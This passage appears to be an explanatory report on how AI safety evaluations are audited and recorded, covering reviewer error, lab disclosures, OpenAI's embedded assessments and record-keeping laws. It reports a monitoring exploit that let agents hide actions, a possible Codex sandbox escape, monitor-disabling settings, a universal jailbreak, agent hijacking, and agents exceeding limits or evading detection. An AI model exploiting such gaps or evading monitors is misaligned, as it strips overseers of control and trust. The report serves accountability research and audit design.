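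A scanner can perform much better on a test set than in an ordinary audit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) tested a cheating detector on 53 transcripts that people had labelled by hand. It caught 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked the answer out, so 94% of its flags were correct. But most of those transcripts contained cheating. If the detector had the same error rates on 1,000 transcripts, 70 of which contained cheating, it would catch about 53 of the 70 and raise about 155 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its flags would then be correct. Twelve honest transcripts are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, but the calculation shows why people need to check the flags and should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

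### Why similar reviewers miss the same faults

Adding more AI readers helps less if they all use the same model. A hidden instruction that fools the model under test tends to fool a reader built on the same model, and models also tend to prefer text they would have written. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this with a formula from reliability engineering for cases where a single cause, such as a power failure, can disable all the backup systems at once.

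Suppose that the reviewers share several components, such as the base model, its training data and the tools that fetch the transcripts. Each shared component *c* has some probability γ_c of making all the reviewers miss a fault together. If these causes are independent, the probability that at least one of them occurs is

γ = 1 − Π(1 − γ_c),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the shared components. If none occurs, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability *q*. The probability that all *k* reviewers miss it is then

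γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ.

As *k* grows, *q*ᵏ shrinks towards zero, but γ remains. Suppose one reader misses 10% of faults and nine-tenths of those misses have a shared cause, so that γ is 9% and *q* is about 1.1%. Two such readers together miss 9.01% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 9%, whereas two independent readers who each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

From the same numbers, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what an internal audit would achieve with ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family. In two of their four classes of fault, it would find and report 5.9% of what the first agent missed, because the second agent catches 9.9% and the audit team reports 60% of what it catches. In the other two classes, rewritten logs and secret coordination between agents, it would find nothing, because they assume that ordinary logs hold no evidence of either. None of these inputs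 comes from measurement, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that they chose the 10% miss rate, the nine-tenths and the 60% themselves. When they varied the last two within a range they considered reasonable, the 5.9% result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. For an external audit with a different vendor's model and attested records, they calculate 77.3% in the classes that it handles worst. This figure also depends on values they chose, and it drops to 45.8% under another reading of one assumption.

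The claim that extra reviewers stop helping also depends on the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge Toeda's criticism that some faults may be harder to find than others, which would also make reviewers miss the same faults. In one model where faults vary in difficulty, matched to the same data on pairs of reviewers, nine reviewers together miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% under the shared-cause formula. Telling the two explanations apart would require measurements with three or more reviewers.

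The scanner results from Mohl and colleagues provide a small test of whether models from different companies miss the same faults. GPT-5.4 missed 30% of the cases in which an agent could get the answer without doing the task, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. If their misses were independent, at least one model would catch about 83% of these cases (1 − 0.30 × 0.58). Together they caught 75%, which suggests some overlap, although the margin of error includes both figures. For the other three faults, the combined results were close to what independence would predict. Using models from two companies therefore seems worthwhile, but the evidence does not show that their misses are independent.

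A review team can reduce the overlap further by using an ordinary program for checks that need no judgement, such as whether an agent downloaded a file containing the answer. People can then read a sample of the rest. In the Hugging Face investigation, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack did most of the reading, an arrangement to avoid if another capable model is available.

### When the second reader is biased too

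A sceptic may object that a review only replaces one fallible opinion with another. The second reviewer may depend on the same developer for access, or may want to become known for overturning a famous result. Kirgis and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which every evaluator needs another evaluator without end. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task that takes thousands of steps, so even an imperfect reader can provide useful evidence. This is a fair answer to doubts about a reader's competence, but does little to answer doubts about motives.

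Several reviewers can correct one another's mistakes. If three reviewers each misgrade 10% of transcripts independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three misread the same ambiguous rule, the majority will be wrong too. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

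Agreement is more convincing when the reviewers are on separate teams and don't know of each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their review of the airline benchmark that Cuadron and others had already found many of the same faults. A wish to agree could not have influenced either team, though both could have shared assumptions about how a customer service agent should behave.

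Adversarial review sets reviewers' biases against each other. In the invented audit, one reviewer would argue that particular failures were really successes, and another would defend the original grades. Both would have to cite specific steps in the transcripts, and a third person would decide. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge findings for a similar purpose, but they have a reason to challenge only the findings that hurt their scores. In a danger test, the developer benefits from low scores and has no reason to challenge a success wrongly graded as a failure, so someone else must have that job.

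When reviewers still disagree, they should publish their individual grades instead of an average. If three reviewers of the invented audit counted 12, 14 and 21 successes, the average would be under 16, well below the threshold of 20. With those grades, a reader could see that one reviewer had counted enough successes to overturn the verdict, and could start by checking the transcripts that only this reviewer had passed.

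## What laboratories, institutes and evaluators keep

A second reviewer can regrade transcripts only if somebody has kept them and will share them. The assessment terms that developers and evaluators publish mostly cover what the evaluator may see and publish, and it is much harder to find out what happens to the evidence afterwards. Readers cannot infer this from a company's policy on customer chats, because that policy covers different data under different contracts.

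### What ordinary tests leave in public

The public record of an outside test is usually a passage in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given early and final versions of its o3 model to outside testers, and that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Because OpenAI decides what is relevant, readers of a card that contains nothing from a tester can't tell whether the tester found nothing or OpenAI left the findings out.

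OpenAI has also described the confidentiality and publication terms for this kind of work. The public doesn't always learn this much. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes don't name the evaluator.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, lists its assessments on its website. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working towards a goal that the developer doesn't want). It found no evidence that the model posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the comparison models. To recheck this finding, a reviewer would need the transcripts of both GPT-5.6 Sol and the comparison models, and a definition of "substantially".

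Government institutes also publish results, but these may not apply to the version on sale. UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. The institute's evidence therefore covers an earlier configuration, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the one it released. Transformer went further and concluded that nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 is safe to release.

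The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The public account of the test is *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published by OpenAI, the auditee. It reports that CAISI found two flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An audit record should include both the initial and revised judgements, because the first could show a reviewer how easily a tester might have stopped too early.

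UK AISI has published more about how it tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of a model at work inside an AI company and links to a paper on the method, which UK AISI developed partly in collaboration with Anthropic. Another evaluator could use the paper to build a similar test, but would need the original transcripts to check the original grades.

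Anthropic and OpenAI have also each run their own tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published their findings at the same time (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). If the tester in such an exercise kept the transcripts and the developer kept its servers' record of the same requests, two companies with opposing interests would hold evidence of the same test. Neither could then change its record without risking a mismatch with the other's.

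METR keeps a collection of incidents in which AI agents overstepped their instructions. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the incidents come from public documents such as system cards, private reports from companies, and METR's own tests. According to the same report, METR rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for it. The collection can show that a kind of behaviour happens, but not how often, because companies chose what to report privately and nobody knows how many incidents they missed. METR has since asked companies to log incidents systematically and to give outside investigators complete transcripts.

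HAL and Terminal-Bench, the public rankings discussed earlier, provide fuller evidence than most of these sources. Both use ordinary tasks, so publishing their transcripts does less harm than publishing those from a test of weapons knowledge. But Terminal-Bench requires transcripts only for passing runs, so its rule wouldn't help someone recheck the 88 failures in the invented audit.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

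In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises".

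OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of the pilot, which appeared on 22 October, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell whether a missing detail was important. The Hugging Face investigation had better terms, since Greenblatt could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

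The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape their security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person running them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents.

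CNA also reports an estimate of how much internal traffic qualified for monitoring when OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model: only about 75% to 94%. An auditor who treated a lack of alarms as evidence of good behaviour would therefore have missed about 6% to 25% of this traffic, plus anything an agent hid. The estimate doesn't show how much OpenAI recorded, because a company can store an agent's actions without having a monitor check them.

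OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their findings apply to the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot. Anyone repeating the tests would need a copy of the July system, because a failure to reproduce the exploit on the current one could mean that the patch worked.

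### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the four organisations "embedded assessors", meaning outsiders who work inside OpenAI. Most of the published terms concern what the assessors may see and say.

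The clearest terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work, due to start in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Transluce will have access to the raw reasoning of a handful of models and to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. That would let it look for faults that might not appear in a summary of the reasoning. It can also run some of its own tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power and devices and must approve each member of the team.

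OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested, which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its work. A reader can use such a list much like a declared scope, since it shows which evidence the verdict doesn't rest on.

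Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If only an internal model behaved dangerously, the public would not learn of it from the published results.

Apollo's agreement is longer and covers more of the training process. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

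- training did not reward the models for subversion, which means covertly working against their developer's intentions;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- the models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI;
- a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is hard for Apollo to check, since an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets, and OpenAI decides which reason applies.

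Apollo's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, has a similar rule for redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well a reader can assess them. It plans two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't answer.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish such information unless it can establish the same fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it is a company statement unrelated to secure hardware. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some evidence reaches the public. If an engineer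 told Apollo that the company had abandoned a test after a bad result, and no written record confirmed it, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks and receives rewards for good ones. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a broader test of the monitoring system, but have not agreed on the test's scope. Goodfire will use its tools to find faults during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

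The table sets out the evidence available under each arrangement and what the published accounts establish about its custody.

| Assessor | Evidence available | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood (July–August pilot) | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI's devices, which stayed on site |
| Apollo | Relevant code and training data; results of training runs, with rewards and available reasoning; copies of models saved during training | Apollo's team works inside OpenAI |
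| METR (first November assessment) | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR's team works inside OpenAI |
| Transluce | Selected models with raw reasoning, internal tests, earlier transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments for safety | OpenAI's devices, on site; later custody, retention period and any cryptographic commitment not stated |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI |

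### Who keeps the evidence afterwards

Transluce's announcement describes access in detail but does not state who will keep its notes, queries and test results when the six weeks end. It mentions no hash of the report and no outside witness. The protocols that OpenAI published for all four assessors have headings for the on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication periods, but none for record retention. A clause on retention could still appear under one of these headings or in an unpublished contract.

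Custody of the notes matters because the assessors work on OpenAI's equipment. In the METR and Redwood pilot, the researchers could not take their devices out of the building. If notes remain on such a device, OpenAI controls part of the evidence behind a verdict about itself. Anyone who later doubted the verdict would have to ask OpenAI for the notes and trust that they were complete. OpenAI has a reason for this arrangement, since the Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. But storing an encrypted copy with a third party, such as a regulator or an archive, would reduce that risk without leaving OpenAI as the only custodian.

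The Safety and Security Committee may end up with the best record of Transluce's work. It will receive the complete findings, and it is independent of OpenAI's managers, though not of OpenAI as a whole. But a report of findings contains less than an audit record. If the committee later wanted to know why Transluce had treated a particular transcript as harmless, it would need the transcript and Transluce's notes on it.

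### The dispute over the September pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic. An announcement in November led to complaints that OpenAI had offered much less.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

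These limits affect what an assessor can find. A company's formal documents record what it decided, while old messages may show what staff knew at the time and which doubts they raised. An employee worried about a test may also be unwilling to speak if the company knows about the conversation. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new terms. They may have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how it deals with outside investigators. thezvi also points out that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking freely.

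Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and chooses whom they may speak to. It also notes that OpenAI, in a footnote to its announcement, calls METR's scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, as its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism about METR's scope doesn't depend on the magazine's neutrality because it rests on OpenAI's own footnote.

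As thezvi observes, the four assessments also omit any check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For instance, Apollo could conclude that a monitor can detect subversive reasoning without examining whether anyone at OpenAI acts on the monitor's alarms.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standard yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September.

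Raw reasoning, training records and unreleased models are valuable evidence that outsiders have rarely seen, and no law forced OpenAI to share them. But the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its access, says it "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI could come closer in later phases. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results influence decisions to release models.

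Anthropic made its pledge first, but there is little sign that it has followed through. In November, TecnoAndroid wrote in *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that the idea came from Anthropic but that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put it into practice. This is one outlet's impression, and it would not reflect any arrangement that Anthropic hadn't announced.

According to the same article, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the access an employee would have, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer would prefer to hide them. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of a model that might do well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down because its developer trained it to pass that test. An outsider could discover this from the training data but not from the score alone.

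### How practice compares with *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* set out recommendations against which readers can judge these arrangements. Its many authors include staff of three of the four assessors (METR, Apollo and Transluce), though according to the paper, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

Brundage and colleagues want the record to include the auditor's procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning, so that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the main steps. For the METR and Redwood pilot, that auditor would need the unpublished 61-page report and a copy of the July monitoring system, which only OpenAI can supply.

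They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Apollo has partly done this by publishing its four claims in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient one. But a claim such as "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" needs a required detection rate before anyone can test it. Without one, Apollo could count a monitor that detects 60% of cases as a success or a failure, so a dated commitment to a rate would strengthen its verdict.

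Brundage and colleagues propose settling disagreements over redactions through arbitration or, once one exists, a body that sets standards for the profession. Transluce has to take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. Going to the committee lets Transluce bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, but everyone who can settle the dispute belongs to the OpenAI organisation. Brundage and colleagues also advise auditors to include the company's responses in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can see which objections it raised and how the auditors dealt with them.

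Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. Transluce has promised to list refused requests, which would let readers draw this inference themselves. For example, if OpenAI declined to provide the transcripts of one test, a reader could reasonably trust that test less.

The recommendations on storage are harder to follow. Brundage and colleagues say that an access agreement should define how auditors may use and store the information they receive, and that a company should not view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions and the model's answers without the auditor's consent. But nobody can recheck the verdict unless someone keeps those questions and answers. The auditor is the obvious choice, but assessors who work entirely on OpenAI's devices can't easily keep them. Storing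 them would add little to the cost of an audit. At roughly four bytes per token, the 50 million tokens of the invented audit would take up about 200 MB, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000.

At higher levels of assurance, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits themselves. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and would resemble the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. It could do little if the auditors had left their working papers with the companies they examined.

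Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use cryptographic logs and attested hardware to detect hidden training, but only at the highest level of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. They also mention a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI that let each side protect its own information. The trial used OpenMined's PySyft software framework and Nvidia GPUs with enclaves. So far, this approach has been used only on small systems outside production.

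An auditor can protect its own documents without waiting for any of this. METR and Redwood's summary could have included a salted hash of the 61-page report without revealing the report's contents. If OpenAI later gave the report to a regulator, METR and Redwood could release the salt, and the regulator could check that it had received the version they delivered.

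## What laws and auditing standards require to be kept

A law can settle who keeps the evidence when the contract between a developer and an auditor doesn't. AI laws in the EU, New York and California mostly regulate what developers write about their tests and what their products log in use. American accounting rules go further by requiring the auditor to keep the working papers behind a verdict. The table includes the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models and AS 1215, the US standard on financial auditors' records.

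| Rule | Who keeps what | How long | Who may inspect it | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and users of high-risk systems keep the logs they control | At least six months | National authorities | None specified |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems keep test procedures, logs and reports | 10 years from release | National authorities | Responsible staff date and sign test reports |
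| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories keep descriptions of evaluations and their results | At least 10 years from release | The EU's AI Office | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Large developers keep enough detail for others to repeat their tests | While the model is deployed, plus five years | No express right to inspect test records | None specified |
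| RAISE Act as amended, and California's SB 53 | Developers keep whatever they redact from published documents | Five years | No express right to inspect | None specified |
| AS 1215 | Financial auditors keep their working papers | Seven years | Official inspectors | No deletions after 14 days; additions dated, named and explained |

### Product logs and test documents in the EU

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to log events automatically while they operate. These logs could help explain why a bank's software turned someone down, but they don't record an auditor's tasks, grades or exclusions. If the auditor tested the system before its release, the logs may not cover the test. The provider might also have deleted them by the time someone questioned the audit a year later.

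The technical documentation is closer to an audit record because it includes test logs and signed test reports. But this rule requires only the provider to keep records, not an independent auditor who tests the same system, and the provider can't file transcripts the auditor never shared. Signing a report doesn't make later changes to the underlying logs detectable unless the report includes a hash of those logs.

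These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

General-purpose models, which include the large language models discussed here, are subject to separate rules that took effect in August 2025. Their developers must document each model's training, testing and test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The code of practice offers one way to comply, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories describe their evaluations in a report to the AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more.

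Five samples are enough to show what a test was like, but not to check its result. If eight of the 100 grades in the invented audit were wrong, five random transcripts would have only about a 35% chance of including at least one wrong grade. The AI Office would need 31 transcripts for a 95% chance, even if its staff recognised every wrong grade. The developer also selects the samples, so the AI Office can't confirm that they are random without a list of all the runs and a selection rule fixed in advance.

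British guidance is vaguer. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK government's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI recommends logging that makes a system auditable but does not specify how much a log proves.

### New York's replication clause

New York almost required AI developers to keep records that outsiders could use to repeat their tests. The first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required these developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep this information for about seven years for a model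 that was on sale for two years.

The clause required developers to record the details only "as and when reasonably possible". The state could ask to see a developer's safety protocol, which describes how it tests its models, but the act gave neither the state nor anyone else an express right to see the test records. A developer could also have met the requirement by keeping the tasks, the harness and a table of results, but no transcripts.

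The final act doesn't contain the replication clause. Hochul had agreed to sign the first version only if legislators then rewrote it. The rewritten law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that she signed it on 27 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original act as in force from 19 March, so the clause may have been law for eight days.

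Hochul's stated reason was that the bill as a whole would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote this from her approval message in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The objection fits the replication clause poorly, because the clause was fairly specific about its purpose and gave an exact retention period.

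The clause may have disappeared simply because the negotiators changed their starting text. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened the talks with a near-copy of California's SB 53, and legislators then negotiated back some stronger terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and a requirement for more detailed safety plans, but not the replication clause. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said that Hochul's proposal went further than the state's technology lobby group, Tech:NYC, had asked, and that the group had even preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

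According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an earlier amendment removed that requirement. In May 2025, several industry associations had objected to annual independent audits in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025). They argued that compulsory reviews and testing before release would burden developers and hold back innovation.

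### What New York still requires

The amended RAISE Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years.

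A summary can leave out far more than a redaction does, and a developer that writes less in the document has less to keep. If the developer in the invented audit wrote "12 successes in 100 runs" and blacked out the task names, it would have to keep the names but not the 100 transcripts, because the transcripts were never in the document.

Two other provisions could still encourage developers to keep evidence. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer accused of misleading the public would want records to defend itself. Large developers must also comply with their own published safety frameworks. The act doesn't require a framework to promise that all evaluation transcripts will be kept for, say, seven years, but if one did, breaking that promise would violate the act, with a penalty of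 up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. Large developers must send it summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, which it could use to ask for more detail about tests. A rule that restored the whole replication clause might be challenged because legislators removed that clause.

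### California's audit laws

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, has the same five-year rule for redacted information. It also requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an outside audit, but both require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk.

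California has since passed two laws about AI auditors. The first, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, as Ramos explains in a local news report. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) dates it to 9 September 2026. The second, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. The governor's office describes the two laws as the country's first standards for third-party AI audits.

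The register could make it easier to find out who has examined a model and whether anyone has complained about the auditor. But under a 2025 version of AB 1405 analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, auditors have to enrol only if they conduct a "covered audit", an audit that a state statute requires an independent auditor to carry out. Audits that developers commission voluntarily, like most of those described so far, would not count.

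The same version requires the state to keep reports of an auditor's misconduct for as long as the auditor is enrolled, plus 10 years. This requirement does not cover the evidence behind a verdict, so a complaint could outlast the transcripts needed to judge it, unless another rule or a contract required the auditor to keep them.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so nobody could sue under it if a company refused to give its auditor a transcript or the auditor deleted its notes.

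Voluntary access also limits how independent an auditor can be. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors on their evidence and on who controls them. On the second, an organisation that the auditee pays gets 2 out of 3. The top grade requires that someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable rights of access. A company could grant such rights in a contract, but the accord alone can't provide them.

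### How financial auditors must keep their papers

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The act requires auditors to keep working papers for at least seven years, in enough detail to support their conclusions. The PCAOB bases its own rule on this requirement and sets out the details in *AS 1215*. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave the standard's main retention rules unchanged.

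Above all, the audit papers must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the auditors did, when they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. For an AI audit, this might be someone who has run similar evaluations of agents but has never worked with this auditor or developer.

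AS 1215 requires the papers to be understandable, but not complete enough for someone to repeat the whole audit. New York's replication clause would have required more detail about the test procedure. But AS 1215 covers the auditor's judgement much better, because it requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, along with records of how they resolved disagreements.

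If the invented AI audit followed the same rules, they would apply in situations such as these:

- A team member thinks that three of the 88 failures were really successes. The auditor keeps the objection and a record of how the team resolved it.
- A reviewer reads every tenth transcript, starting with run 4. The papers state the starting point and the interval, so someone else can find the same transcripts.
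- The developer cancels the audit after 60 runs. The auditor still keeps the papers, for seven years from the day the work stopped.
- The papers don't show whether a grader ran on every failure. A colleague's later assurance that it did isn't enough without other persuasive evidence.
- The auditor finds a wrong grade two months after the report. They add the correction with the date, their name and the reason, and leave the original grade in the file.

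The rule on cancelled audits is especially useful for AI because the auditor would have to keep the evidence even if the developer stopped the audit when the results looked bad. The rule works best with a register of engagements, where inspectors could see that the cancelled audit existed.

The audit firm's office that issues the report must make sure the papers are kept, including papers from other firms that did part of the work. It must hold those papers or have access to them. An AI assessor whose notes remain on the developer's devices would struggle to meet this requirement unless the contract guaranteed access for the full seven years.

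Auditors must finish their procedures and obtain sufficient evidence before they release the report. The PCAOB has cut the time they then have to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). After the deadline, they may add documents but not delete any. The standard doesn't require a hash of the file or a copy outside the firm, so a firm that breaks the rule may escape detection if nobody inside it reports it and inspectors notice nothing unusual.

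### The KPMG case

In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over altered working papers and cheating on internal training exams. Senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then oversaw a programme to review and revise some of the papers for those audits after KPMG had issued its audit reports, so that inspectors would find fewer faults.

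The scheme came to light in early 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported the leak and the firm told the regulators. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) notes that the PCAOB had issued an alert in April 2016 about improper changes to audit papers in connection with inspections. Neither that alert nor the rules in AS 1215 had exposed the scheme.

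If KPMG had sent the PCAOB a hash of each file on the day it issued the report, inspectors could have detected later changes to the papers. They couldn't have told from the hash alone whether the changes were improper, because firms then had 45 days to finish assembling their files. A Merkle tree with a separate entry for each document would have shown which documents had changed, and saved copies of the originals would have shown what KPMG had altered in them. AI auditors could take the same precaution more easily, because each transcript is final when its run ends and nobody has a legitimate reason to revise it afterwards.

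## Privacy, secrecy and security costs

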